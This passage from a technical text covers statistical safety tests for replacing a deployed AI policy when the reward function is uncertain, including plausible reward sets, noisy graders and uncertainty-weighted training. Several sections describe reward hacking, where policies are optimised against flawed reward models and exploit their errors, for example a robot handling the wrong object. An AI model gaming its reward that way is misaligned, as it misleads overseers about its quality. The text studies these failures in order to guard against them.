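They propose learning two sets instead. The smaller set contains reward functions that make the expert's policy optimal in every environment consistent with the data. The larger set contains those that make it optimal in at least one such environment. Their algorithm, PIRLO, estimates both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated smaller set contains only rewards from the true set of compatible rewards, and the estimated larger set contains all of them.

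A safety test needs the larger set because any compatible reward function left out could be the true one. But PIRLO's guarantee assumes an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, and it covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. The bound on the number of trajectories it needs also includes a term that grows with the sixth power of the episode length.

### Too little feedback, or the wrong kind

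The survey and the staff records both leave a range of possible values for λ. The survey's range of 1.6 to 2.8 comes from having too few answers, so more answers would narrow it. The range from the staff records comes from *partial identifiability*, which means that several reward functions would produce exactly the same feedback. More records of the same kind cannot distinguish between these functions, so the company would need a different kind of evidence, such as a new question or a trial of another way of working.

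Most real datasets have both problems. One way to tell how much each contributes is to compute the plausible set from a quarter of the data and again from all of it. More of the same feedback is worth collecting if the second set is about half as wide, but not if the width has hardly changed.

Partial identifiability is harmless if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same decision. If the interval had been 0.5 to 2, the candidate would have been better at every λ in it, at least on the estimated rates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that an earlier approach checked only whether the remaining functions were equivalent for the intended use, so a failed check could mean a trivial disagreement or a disastrous one. Their method measures the size of the disagreement.

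They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward function. The constraints differ a good deal in strength:

| Feedback | Reward functions that remain |
|---|---|
| The expert's policy is optimal | Those under which no policy has a higher value |
| The expert's policy is within t of optimal | Those under which no policy beats it by more than t |
| A choice between two trajectories, made without error | Those that give the chosen trajectory at least as high a return |
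| An exact choice probability under Bradley–Terry | Those with the one gap in returns that produces this probability |

The plausible set contains the reward functions that satisfy every constraint. Lazzati and Metelli compare two policies by finding the lowest and highest difference in their values, m and M, over that set. The midpoint (m + M)/2 is the single estimate with the smallest worst-case error, (M − m)/2.

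One example uses a simulated road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it. Alice likes these objects to different degrees, and the analyst has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories, the reward functions consistent with this evidence give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint of this range is 0.20, which has an error of at most 0.82. Relying on any one of the remaining reward functions could give an error of up to 1.64.

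The experiment used the exact policies and dynamics, so the whole range comes from reward uncertainty. A safety test that allowed for every remaining reward function would reject the switch to steering right because the lowest difference is negative, even though steering right is actually better. Six pieces of feedback are very few, and the experiment is only meant as an illustration.

In the invented example, the estimated value difference is +0.08 at λ = 0.5 and −0.02 at λ = 3. A safety test has to check whether the difference could be negative, so the midpoint of +0.03 is not enough reason to accept the candidate, though it is a sensible estimate of the difference.

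Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, computes the range from data. With enough data, the error it reports is within a chosen margin of the correct value with probability at least 1 − δ. But it treats every comparison as correct, so a single mistaken comparison can remove the true reward function from the set, and two contradictory comparisons can leave no function that ranks one option above the other.

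### Measuring the uncertainty of learned rewards

Reward models for language models have thousands or even billions of parameters instead of one unknown λ. Liu and colleagues keep the reward linear but take its features from inside a language model, which turns each prompt and response into 2,048 numbers. They also let raters differ in reliability by multiplying the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model by a score that depends on the rater's background. A rater with a score of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative score tends to choose the worse response.

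Estimating the rewards and the reliability scores together correctly widens the intervals. In simulations with a simple three-feature reward, the 95% intervals for the rewards of individual responses contained the true value in about 92% to 94% of trials with 200 comparisons, about 92% with 400 and about 95% with 600. The researchers consider this close to the target. It is less reassuring for a safety test, because an interval that misses the true value 8% of the time already exceeds a 5% error budget. The simulated raters also behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the simulations don't test how well the intervals work when raters behave differently.

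The team then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. For two film reviews, the estimated rewards were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so the data did not show which was better. For two replies to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, the interval for the difference ran from 0.384 to 2.708. The reply with the higher reward was a recipe for a tequila drink. The other reply used vodka, as a Bloody Mary does, but went on to include unrelated messages.

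The lower bounds seem to be useful. Choosing the response with the highest lower bound, instead of the one with the highest estimate, gave better scores in 17 of 20 comparisons. However, the scores came from another reward model, not from people.

Such intervals hold for one reward at a time. A plausible set has to contain the whole reward function, so the region must cover all 2,048 weights at once. By the formula for c, it would extend about 46 standard errors in every direction instead of 1.96. A test that uses only one number from the reward function can avoid much of this widening.

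*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a reward model. Two train an ensemble, a group of models whose disagreement measures uncertainty. One ensemble adds several small networks to a fixed language model, and the other adjusts the language model itself in several slightly different ways. The third switches off random parts of a single model and records how much its rewards change. The fourth places a probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward. All four produce a reward r and an uncertainty u, and set the bounds at r ± βu, where β is a scaling factor.

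The fourth method uses a matrix much like J but leaves out the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to save computing time. Each factor is at most 1/4, so with plenty of data, leaving them out makes u at most half as large as it should be, and β has to be larger to compensate.

The study trained the models mainly on about 62,000 comparisons and evaluated them on RewardBench, a separate collection. One calibration test groups comparisons by predicted probability and checks how often people made the predicted choice. If a model predicts 70% for a group, people should have made that choice in about 70% of the comparisons. Another test uses the probability bounds and counts an error only when the actual frequency lies outside them.

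In the two model sizes that the researchers examined most closely, predictions were off by less than 0.1 on average and bounds by less than 0.01. The linear method did best in most settings, but not all. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and models already trained to predict preferences did better. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

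These results are encouraging, but the test of the bounds is lenient. Bounds of 0 and 1 would pass it perfectly despite being uninformative, which is why *RewardUQ* also counts how often a model's predictions are both confident and correct. Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose people prefer the first response 90% of the time in half the comparisons and 50% of the time in the other half, and a model gives a lower bound of 65% for all of them. The average is 70%, so the test finds no error, although the bound is too high for half the comparisons. A safety test depends on how often the bounds contain the true reward, which this kind of calibration does not establish.

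### When the model of people is wrong

A plausible set's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the true reward function. A 95% set has 95% coverage only if the true function belongs to the class of functions considered and the model of how people give feedback is correct. Otherwise, more data can reduce coverage, because the set shrinks around the wrong function until it almost never contains the true one.

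The Bradley–Terry fit can give the wrong λ when raters choose in a way the model excludes. Suppose that customers are distracted for 24% of their answers and choose at random, and always pick the better outcome the rest of the time. If λ is above 1, 88% will choose the resolved request in the first survey question and 12% in the second. These are the same survey results as before, but now they are equally likely whether λ is 1.1, 3 or 50. The Bradley–Terry fit still gives 2, with a range of 1.8 to 2.3 if there are 400 answers to each question. If λ is really 3, the company will conclude that the candidate is better when it is worse.

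The reliability scores of Liu and colleagues would not fix this. In their model, a less reliable rater is less sensitive to reward gaps but still becomes nearly certain when the gap is large enough, whereas a distracted customer can make a mistake however large the gap is. A different question can expose the problem, such as whether people would accept one harmful error in exchange for two resolutions. With λ = 2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split, while distracted customers would split 88 to 12 in one direction or the other unless λ were exactly 2.

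The company can more safely assume only that most answers favour the better outcome. The survey then shows that λ is above 1, which is correct for the distracted customers. Combined with the staff records, this leaves a range of 1 to 3. Similarly, if the company assumes only that its staff's normal pace is within 0.01 of the best value, the interval from the staff records widens from 0.5 to 3 to 0.25 to 3.5. Weaker assumptions give a wider set and more refusals, but the set is more likely to contain the true λ.

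Disagreement among raters causes a different problem. Suppose each customer follows the Bradley–Terry model with a weight of 2 on a resolution, but 90% of them have λ = 1.5 and the other 10%, perhaps because they have more to lose, have λ = 15. The average λ is 2.85, at which the candidate is slightly worse than the incumbent. In a pooled survey, about 24% would choose the resolved request with an error, and the fit would give λ ≈ 1.6. The minority would reject the error almost every time even if their λ were much lower than 15, so the survey result barely reflects how strongly they feel. A large survey would produce a narrow range around 1.6 that excludes both the average and the minority's value.

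Liu and colleagues assume that all raters share one reward function and differ only in reliability, so a group with unusual values can be mistaken for an unreliable one and its answers given less weight. Other researchers fit a separate reward function for each rater, but Liu and colleagues note that this work doesn't quantify the uncertainty in its reward estimates. With reliable intervals for each group, a company could use a range spanning all of them, which would contain the average under any weighting of the groups. Here the range would run from 1.5 to 15, and the test would not approve the replacement. The company would then have to decide, on grounds other than statistics, whose preferences count and how much.

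The reward model may also leave out a feature that people care about. Suppose the survey describes a harmful error as a wrong delivery date, and customers assign it a penalty of 1. Some of the candidate's errors instead cancel an order, which deserves a penalty of 6. If half of its extra errors are cancellations, the average penalty is 3.5 and the value difference is 0.10 − 0.04 × 3.5 = −0.04. The company would accept a worse policy even though the survey measured the penalty for a wrong delivery date correctly. A missing feature can also distort the weights on the others. If responses with errors tend to be friendlier, and raters like friendliness, a model that omits friendliness will underestimate the penalty for an error.

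Adding missing features helps when someone can think of them or a language model's internal features capture them, but every extra feature widens the confidence region. The company could instead allow for an unknown omission of limited size. If the omission changes a policy's average score by at most ε per request, the value difference can change by at most 2ε. At λ = 1, the candidate's lower confidence bound was 0.023, so it would still pass with ε = 0.01 but not with ε = 0.02. The cancelled orders lower the difference by 0.10, far more than the 2ε margin in either case. The company would have to choose ε by judgement, because a survey about delivery dates contains no answers about cancelled orders.

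## The error of treating one estimated reward as the true one

Suppose the company trusts its survey about delivery dates and tests the candidate at λ = 1, but 40% of each policy's harmful errors are cancelled orders, which carry a penalty of 6 instead of 1. The true λ is then 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, and the candidate is worse than the incumbent by 0.02 per request.

To see how often the test would pass this candidate, take the trial's estimated differences and standard errors as the actual ones. Over many repeated trials, the estimated value difference at λ = 1 would vary around 0.06 with a standard error of 0.0224. The candidate passes when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, which happens with probability

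Φ(0.06/0.0224 − 1.645) = Φ(2.68 − 1.645) ≈ 0.85

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The company allowed an error rate of 5%, but its rate of false passes is 85%.

The same 85% appeared earlier as the chance of passing a candidate with a true advantage of 0.06. The figures agree because λ doesn't affect what happens in the trial. The two policies resolve the same requests and make the same errors however much those errors harm customers. A test that assumes λ = 1 therefore passes the candidate equally often whether the true λ is 1 or 3, but the passes are correct only if it is 1. The test keeps its 5% limit on false passes for any candidate that is worse at λ = 1, but this candidate is worse at λ = 3 and not at λ = 1.

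### Why more data make it worse

| Amount of trial data | Standard error at λ = 1 | Passes if the test assumes λ = 1 | Passes if the test uses the true λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.045 | 38% | 2.7% |
| Original | 0.022 | 85% | 1.4% |
| Four times | 0.011 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

A larger trial makes a false pass less likely if λ is right, but if λ is wrong, the rate of false passes rises from near 5% with almost no data towards 100% as the trial grows.

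The estimate's total error has two parts. If r̂ is the estimated reward function and R the true one, then

estimate − Δ(R) = [estimate − Δ(r̂)] + [Δ(r̂) − Δ(R)]

The first bracket is sampling error, with a typical size of 0.022 in the original trial. The second is the error from the reward, which is 0.06 − (−0.02) = 0.08. This equals the error in λ (2) times the difference in harmful-error rates (0.04), and adding more requests does not change it. The lower confidence bound subtracts a margin for sampling error only, so as the trial grows, the margin shrinks and the bound settles near 0.06, although the true value is −0.02.

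*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations where several judges of unequal reliability compared language models. A standard model that treated the judges as equally reliable produced 95% intervals that contained the true scores less than 95% of the time, and the shortfall grew with the number of comparisons.

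Automatic graders cause a similar problem when a company uses one language model to label another's responses as failures. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, study tests of whether a failure rate is below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the grader catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good responses. If a model fails 30% of the time, the grader would flag only 21.5% of its responses. With 10,000 automatic labels, a test that treats them as correct would pass this model almost every time.

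Feng and colleagues correct for this by estimating the grader's error rates from a small set of human labels and adjusting the limit. A true failure rate of 25% corresponds to a flagged rate of 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 18.75%, so the flagged rate has to be below 18.75% by a margin. With 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, their formula gives a margin of about 5 percentage points. Nearly all of this margin comes from uncertainty about the grader, so more human labels would reduce it much faster than more automatic ones. Another 90,000 automatic labels would reduce it by less than a tenth of a point.

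### Which reward errors change the decision

An error in the estimated reward can leave the decision unchanged. If the true λ were 2, the test at λ = 1 would overstate the value difference by 0.04, but the candidate would still be better. A false pass requires the estimated and true rewards to rank the two policies differently, which happens here only when the true λ is above 2.5.

The opposite error can lead the company to reject a better policy. If it assumed λ = 3 when the true value was 1, it would pass the candidate in only 1.4% of trials, although the candidate is better by 0.06. Assuming a high λ can also make a harmful change look beneficial, so it isn't always the cautious choice. Suppose the candidate is already in use and someone proposes going back to the old policy. At the true λ of 1, that change loses 0.06 per request, but at an assumed λ of 3 it appears to gain 0.02.

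Error in the estimated reward does not affect the comparison between two policies when it shifts both estimated values equally. If the estimated reward is 0.3 too high on every request, both values are 0.3 too high and the difference between them is unchanged.

A company that uses the same imperfect grader for both policies can still accept a worse one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the bias from taking a grader's labels as correct. Suppose the grader is right 80% of the time on both good and bad responses, whichever policy produced them. By that formula, it would flag harmful errors in 26% of the incumbent's requests and 28.4% of the candidate's. The true rates are 10% and 14%, so the measured gap is 2.4 points instead of 4. At λ = 3, the value difference would appear to be 0.10 − 3 × 0.024 = +0.028 when it is really −0.02. The company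 would accept the candidate even though it knew the right λ.

A grader can also be less accurate for one policy than for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of measuring a grader's accuracy once and applying the same correction to several models. If the candidate writes more fluently, for example, the grader may miss more of its errors.

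### How a search finds the errors

So far, the company's mistake about λ had nothing to do with how it found the candidate. Usually the same estimated reward also guides the search, so the search favours policies that the reward overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with three possible responses to a prompt. The reward puts 60% of its weight on how acceptable a response really is and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

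| Response | Probability under the incumbent | True acceptability | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The estimated reward ranks the incumbent's two common responses correctly, so it looks sound on the incumbent's responses. But a policy that maximises it will always give the third response. This raises the average estimated reward from 0.55 to 0.64 and lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.40. A safety test that used the same reward would wrongly show an improvement, and more samples would increase the statistical confidence in that result.

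High-confidence policy improvement tests a candidate policy on data that the search for it did not use. This does not protect against errors in the reward function, because the same function scores both sets of data, and a response it overrates gets the same inflated score in fresh data.

The effect can be large even when the errors are random and small. Suppose a search covers 100 candidates, each 0.01 worse than the incumbent, and the estimated reward adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each value difference. A candidate picked at random would pass a trial of the original size about 11% of the time, but the candidate with the highest value under the estimated reward would pass about 87% of the time, even if the company knew exactly how every candidate behaves.

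Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a limit on this effect. When a search picks the highest-scoring of K responses, and the scoring errors have variance v and no heavy tails, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v ln K)

plus any error common to all the responses, which doesn't affect the choice among them. Going from 100 responses to 10,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. The result covers choosing from a fixed source of responses, and also step-by-step search if the errors stay equally well behaved at each step. It does not cover training in which the policy learns to produce responses of a kind that the reward model scores badly.

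Training a policy on an estimated reward can eventually lower its true reward, a well-known pattern first measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The experiments trained policies on one reward model and scored them with another, the "gold" model, which stood in for the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result: the gold reward at first rises with the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point, then peaks and falls. This distance is the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed. The position of the peak depends on how many human comparisons went into the reward model.

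Average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared rewards that are wrong in different places. When the reward reversed the order of the very best responses, results looked acceptable for small changes in the policy but collapsed for larger ones. The paper concludes that a reward model can guide training effectively if it ranks the high-quality responses correctly. *CriticHack* (2026) found a related problem with Robometer, a robotics reward model that distinguished success from failure well overall. Optimising a policy against it could raise both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object, and a test that counted only successes would have approved that policy.

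### Weighting rewards by their uncertainty

During training, an algorithm can rely less on rewards that are less certain. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), now titled *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, develops a method for doing this.

They first checked how much reward models disagree by training ten small scoring layers on top of one language model, all with the same human comparisons, and having them score the same responses. The median variance of the scores was above 3.8 in all four test collections. The gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses also varied, so the models did not disagree only because some scored everything higher.

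In a three-arm example, each arm is a possible response to a prompt. The first arm has the lowest true reward but the highest estimated reward, and its estimate is very uncertain. The other two have lower but more reliable estimates. An algorithm that follows the estimates makes the worst response more common, whereas one that accounts for the uncertainty makes the other two more common.

For example, suppose three arms have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, their estimates have standard deviations of 4, 0.5 and 0.5, and the incumbent policy chooses each arm a third of the time. An ordinary update changes each arm's probability in proportion to its estimated reward minus the average estimate. Multiplying these changes by the true rewards and adding them up gives the change in expected true reward, which is positive exactly when the third arm's estimate is higher than the first's. The gap between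 those two estimates has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 4, so the update lowers the expected true reward about 31% of the time.

Banerjee and Gopalan define this probability as the policy's *risk*:

risk = Pr( V(π₁, R) ≤ V(π₀, R) )

The probability of this error resembles the probability of a false pass, but the randomness comes from a different source. The safety tests described so far hold the reward fixed and account for how the result could change with a new set of trajectories. Here, the policy's behaviour is known, and the uncertainty is in how the result would change with a new reward model. The method also has no way to reject an update, so a worse policy would still replace the old one.

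Their update divides each reward by its variance. The change in the probability of response y is proportional to

(r̂(y) − c) / σ²(y)

where σ²(y) is the variance of the estimated reward and c is an average reward that gives more weight to the reliable estimates. In the invented example, the uncertain first arm now has almost no influence. Whether the update is an improvement depends almost entirely on whether the third arm's estimate is above the second's, and the risk falls to about 7%.

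The paper proves that this update has the lowest risk in a broad family of updates that limit the size of the change in different ways. The proof assumes that the estimates are normally distributed around the true rewards and that the change is small enough for every response to keep a nonzero probability. The size of the risk depends on the unknown true rewards, so the method cannot by itself ensure that the risk stays below a chosen δ.

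In simulations that satisfied these assumptions, with 50 to 1,000 arms, the weighted update did worse than the incumbent in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the ordinary update. The benefit depends on a good estimate of the variance. In one simulation, the risk was 3.4% when uncertainty was ignored, 5.2% when the variance was estimated from three reward models, and 2.3% when it was estimated from five.

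The exact update isn't practical for language models, because the probability of a long response is too small for the calculation. The practical version, RAPO, uses the weighted rewards with the KL limit from standard training. On sets of 16 candidate responses, which are small enough to compute everything exactly, RAPO matched the optimal risk of about 23% when the incumbent gave every candidate the same probability. When the most likely candidate was 20 times as likely as the least likely, RAPO's risk was 27%, compared with 32% for ordinary training with the same kind of limit.

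For the full training experiments, the researchers built twenty reward models from 9,691 human comparisons. They used each in turn as the estimated reward and calculated the variance from the other nineteen. They used a separate reward model, also based on human preferences, as the true reward. The table shows the share of trained policies that scored no better than the starting policy under this separate model.

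| Model and training method | KL limit 0.5 | KL limit 2 | KL limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

Ordinary training became riskier as the policy moved further, as expected if it was exploiting reward errors. A simpler correction from earlier work, subtracting a tenth of the variance from each reward, made almost no difference.

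The Qwen results are striking but need checking. The paper reports 20 Qwen samples in its text but 60 to 69 in a table, and the 4.7% figure at the widest limit doesn't correspond to a whole number of policies out of either 20 or 69. The samples also come from only twenty reward models, so they are not all independent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five reward models, the risk rose to between 14% and 22% for RAPO and between 48% and 74% for ordinary training. Ordinary training doesn't use the variance, so something else must have changed between the experiments. RAPO's advantage is large enough that it is probably real despite these problems, but its exact size is uncertain.

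### Errors that every reward model shares

The assumption that estimates are normally distributed around the true rewards leaves out systematic error. Under that assumption, averaging enough independent reward models would recover the true rewards. But the company's error is systematic. Twenty reward models fitted to the survey about delivery dates might all estimate λ at between 0.9 and 1.1. Their variance would be tiny, so a method that divides by the variance would give a lot of weight to a penalty that is only a third of the right size.

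The experiments suggest that the theory's assumptions fail. Under those assumptions, even an ordinary update makes the policy worse less than half the time, but ordinary training of Qwen made it worse 64% of the time at the widest limit. Systematic error is one possible reason. The updates may also be too large, since the paper acknowledges that its language-model experiments fall outside the range its theorem covers. In addition, the twenty reward models share one underlying language model, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

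More varied reward models help only partly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models trained separately from the start worked better than groups that differed only in the final stage of training, but policies could still exploit errors that all the members shared. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four automatic judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because they measured the errors against another model, and noise in that model makes the judges look more alike than they are.

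Afrin and Shihab also prove that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every judge overrates a response by 0.5, their scores are the same as if the response were better by 0.5. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a person checking the response, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states such an assumption explicitly. The method gives less weight to rewards on which value estimates or human raters disagree, and Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward exploitation, using simulated raters. The method assumes that the expected error in a reward is at most some increasing function of the measured disagreement. The survey about delivery dates could violate this assumption, because customers can give similar answers even when the question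 leaves out part of the harm.

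## Why the test bounds a difference in value

A safety test can avoid relying on a single estimated reward by checking both policies under every reward function in the plausible set. One way is to bound each policy's value separately. The test finds the candidate's lowest plausible value and the incumbent's highest, and accepts the candidate if

min V(π₁, r) > max V(π₀, r)

The alternative is to subtract first, using the same reward function for both policies, and to accept the candidate if the lowest difference is above zero:

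min [V(π₁, r) − V(π₀, r)] > 0

In both formulas, r ranges over the plausible set. They ignore sampling error, so V is each policy's actual value under r.

If the plausible set contains the true reward function, neither rule can accept a worse candidate. But separate bounds are never less strict than a bound on the difference. For any plausible r, V(π₁, r) is at least the candidate's lowest value and V(π₀, r) is at most the incumbent's highest, so

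V(π₁, r) − V(π₀, r) ≥ min V(π₁, ·) − max V(π₀, ·)

This inequality holds for every plausible r, including the one with the lowest difference. If the right-hand side is above zero, so is the lowest difference, and any candidate that passes with separate bounds also passes with a bound on the difference. A candidate can fail with separate bounds and still pass with a bound on the difference, because its lowest value and the incumbent's highest can come from different reward functions, when only one function can be the true one.

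In the invented example, the staff records left λ between 0.5 and 3. The candidate is worse at λ = 3, so both rules keep the incumbent. Suppose the staff then try a slightly slower pace, at which they resolve 68.8% of requests and make a harmful error in 4%, and again go back to their normal pace. As before, their choice implies that 0.70 − 0.05λ ≥ 0.688 − 0.04λ, so λ is at most 1.2.

| λ | Incumbent's value | Candidate's value | Value difference |
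|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | +0.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.432 | +0.052 |

Separate bounds compare 0.432 with 0.45, and the candidate fails. The lowest difference is 0.052, so the candidate passes a test of the difference.

Separate bounds count each of the candidate's errors as 1.2 lost resolutions but each of the incumbent's as only 0.5. This inconsistency puts the candidate at a disadvantage equal to the incumbent's error rate times the width of the interval, or 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07. To pass, a new policy with the incumbent's 10% error rate would need a resolution rate more than 7 percentage points higher, although any increase would make it better at every λ. With the original interval of 0.5 to 3, it would need an increase of more than 25 points. Petrik and colleagues note that when the uncertainty is large, even the incumbent may fail such a test against itself. It would fail here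 because its lowest value, 0.38, is below its highest, 0.45.

Comparing the two policies' lowest values would be too lenient. For example, the earlier proposal to go back from the candidate to the old policy, with λ between 0.5 and 3, would pass because the old policy's lowest value is 0.20 and the candidate's is 0.18. But at λ = 0.5 the change would lose 0.08 per request. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, also object to judging policies by their worst-case values, because this generally leads to conservative choices. They instead use regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same reward function. A safety test also compares two policies under the same reward function, but with the incumbent in place of the best policy.

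### What cancels

In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two rewards affects a choice, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. Comparisons therefore cannot show how high the rewards are, no matter how many people make. Unless the analyst limits the rewards by assumption, the candidate's plausible values have no lower limit, and no candidate could pass a test that bounds each policy's value separately.

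Subtracting one value from the other removes this problem. A shift b(x) that depends only on the prompt x adds the average of b(x) to both values, so it cancels. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) rely on this in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm uses the likelihood of people's choices to build a set of plausible reward functions, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a reference. They explain that they need a reference because comparisons measure the uncertainty in the gap between two rewards, but not in either reward alone. They recommend a reference that also supplied some of the compared trajectories. In a safety test the reference is the incumbent, so the comparisons should include its responses.

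The shift cancels only if both policies face the same mix of prompts. Suppose customers who have a complaint score every response 0.3 lower than other customers do. If complaints made up 40% of requests when the company measured the incumbent and 20% when it measured the candidate, the candidate would gain 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 from the change in the mix of customers. That is as large as its estimated advantage at λ = 1.

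In multi-turn conversations, the reward may include a constant for each turn, such as a small penalty for taking the customer's time. This adds the constant times the average number of turns to a policy's value, so it cancels only if both policies' conversations have the same average length. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 per turn and the candidate's conversations are two turns longer on average. The value difference falls by 0.04, which turns the candidate's advantage of 0.02 at λ = 2 into a loss of 0.02. People would have to compare conversations of different lengths to reveal this penalty, because it cancels when the lengths are equal.

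Multiplying a reward function by a positive number multiplies the value difference by the same number and keeps its sign. The reward's units therefore don't matter when the test checks only whether the difference is above zero, but they do when it requires a minimum improvement. The lowest difference of 0.052 barely meets a required margin of 0.05. If a resolved request earned two points instead of one, with the penalty doubled to match, the difference would be 0.104, and a candidate with half the improvement would also meet the margin.

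The scale of a fitted reward model depends on how consistently people answer. In the model fitted to the survey, a resolution had a weight of 1.99. If customers had answered more consistently, that weight would have been larger and any fixed margin would have been easier to meet. A company can avoid this problem by stating the margin in units of resolved requests.

A scale that varies between prompts can change the sign of the difference in value. A candidate that gains 0.2 on half the prompts and loses 0.1 on the others is better by 0.05 on average. If the scale is three times as large on the prompts where it loses, it is worse by 0.05.

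### Paired evaluation

Running both policies on the same prompts also makes the estimated difference more precise. If A and B are the two policies' scores on a prompt,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the same prompts tend to be easy or hard for both policies, and this reduces the variance of the estimated difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction "free" and recommends that developers publish the correlations between models' scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons generally.

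Suppose the company runs both policies on the same 1,200 requests. Both policies resolve 45% of them, only the candidate resolves another 15%, and only the incumbent resolves another 5%, so the resolution rates are still 60% for the candidate and 50% for the incumbent. Treating the results as separate samples gives a variance of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 per request and a standard error of 0.020. The covariance is 0.45 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.15, so pairing reduces the variance to 0.49 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.19 and the standard error to 0.013. About 465 paired requests would give the same precision as separate samples of 1,200 for each policy.

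*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends pairing to more than two models and allows for similarities between questions on the same subject. In a test of six models on 1,497 shared questions, claims that one model was better than another were supported only after the analysis accounted for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

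Pairing is harder in a live trial, where each customer gets only one response. A company can instead run a stored prompt through both policies and have people score both responses. It can't replay a long conversation this way, because the customer's later messages depend on the earlier responses.

Logged data offer a similar gain in precision. *Δ-OPE* (2024) estimates the difference in value between a candidate and the incumbent policy directly from logs, which amounts to weighting each outcome by the difference between the two policies' importance weights. In the earlier refund example, the candidate's weights were 2 for a refund and 0.75 for a refusal. The incumbent's weight is always 1, so the differences are +1 and −0.25. If 90% of customers are satisfied after a refund and 70% after a refusal, the variance per logged case is about 0.43 when estimating the candidate's value and 0.21 when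 estimating the difference. The difference is easier to estimate than the candidate's value only if twice the covariance between the two policies' estimates exceeds the variance of the incumbent's estimate.

Cases where the two policies choose each action with the same probability contribute nothing to the difference and add no noise. *Policy Learning with Abstention* creates such cases by letting a learned policy abstain and using the baseline's choice instead.

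Approximate tests can fail when the two policies are almost identical. Suppose their results differ on only three of 1,000 paired requests, and the candidate does better on all three. The average difference is 0.003 with a standard error of 0.0017. That is 1.73 standard errors above zero, so the candidate passes at the usual threshold of 1.645. But even if each policy were equally likely to do better where they differ, all three results would favour the candidate one time in eight. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) therefore requires that the two policies not be too close, and describes a correction that keeps the estimated variance above zero. The guarantee of Schweisthal and colleagues also assumes that the variances don't approach zero.

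### Robust baseline regret

Petrik and colleagues, who take the reward function as known, bounded the difference when the uncertainty concerns the transitions, which are the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. Writing ρ(π, ξ) for a policy's expected return under transitions ξ, they look for the policy π that maximises

min over plausible ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π₀, ξ)]

They describe this as minimising *robust baseline regret*, the most that the new policy could lose relative to the incumbent.

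Their example has two situations. In the first, the incumbent earns 1 point less than the optimal policy. In the second, both policies make the same choice, which earns +10 or −10 depending on the unknown transitions. In total, the optimal policy earns 11 or −9, and the incumbent earns 10 or −10. A test that bounds each policy's value separately compares the optimal policy's worst case, −9, with the incumbent's best case, 10, and rejects the optimal policy, even though it earns 1 point more whichever transitions hold.

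The best candidate may have to choose at random. For example, action A might gain 1 over the incumbent under one set of transitions and nothing under another, while action B does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing each half the time guarantees an expected gain of 0.5. The same would happen with two plausible reward functions that gave these gains.

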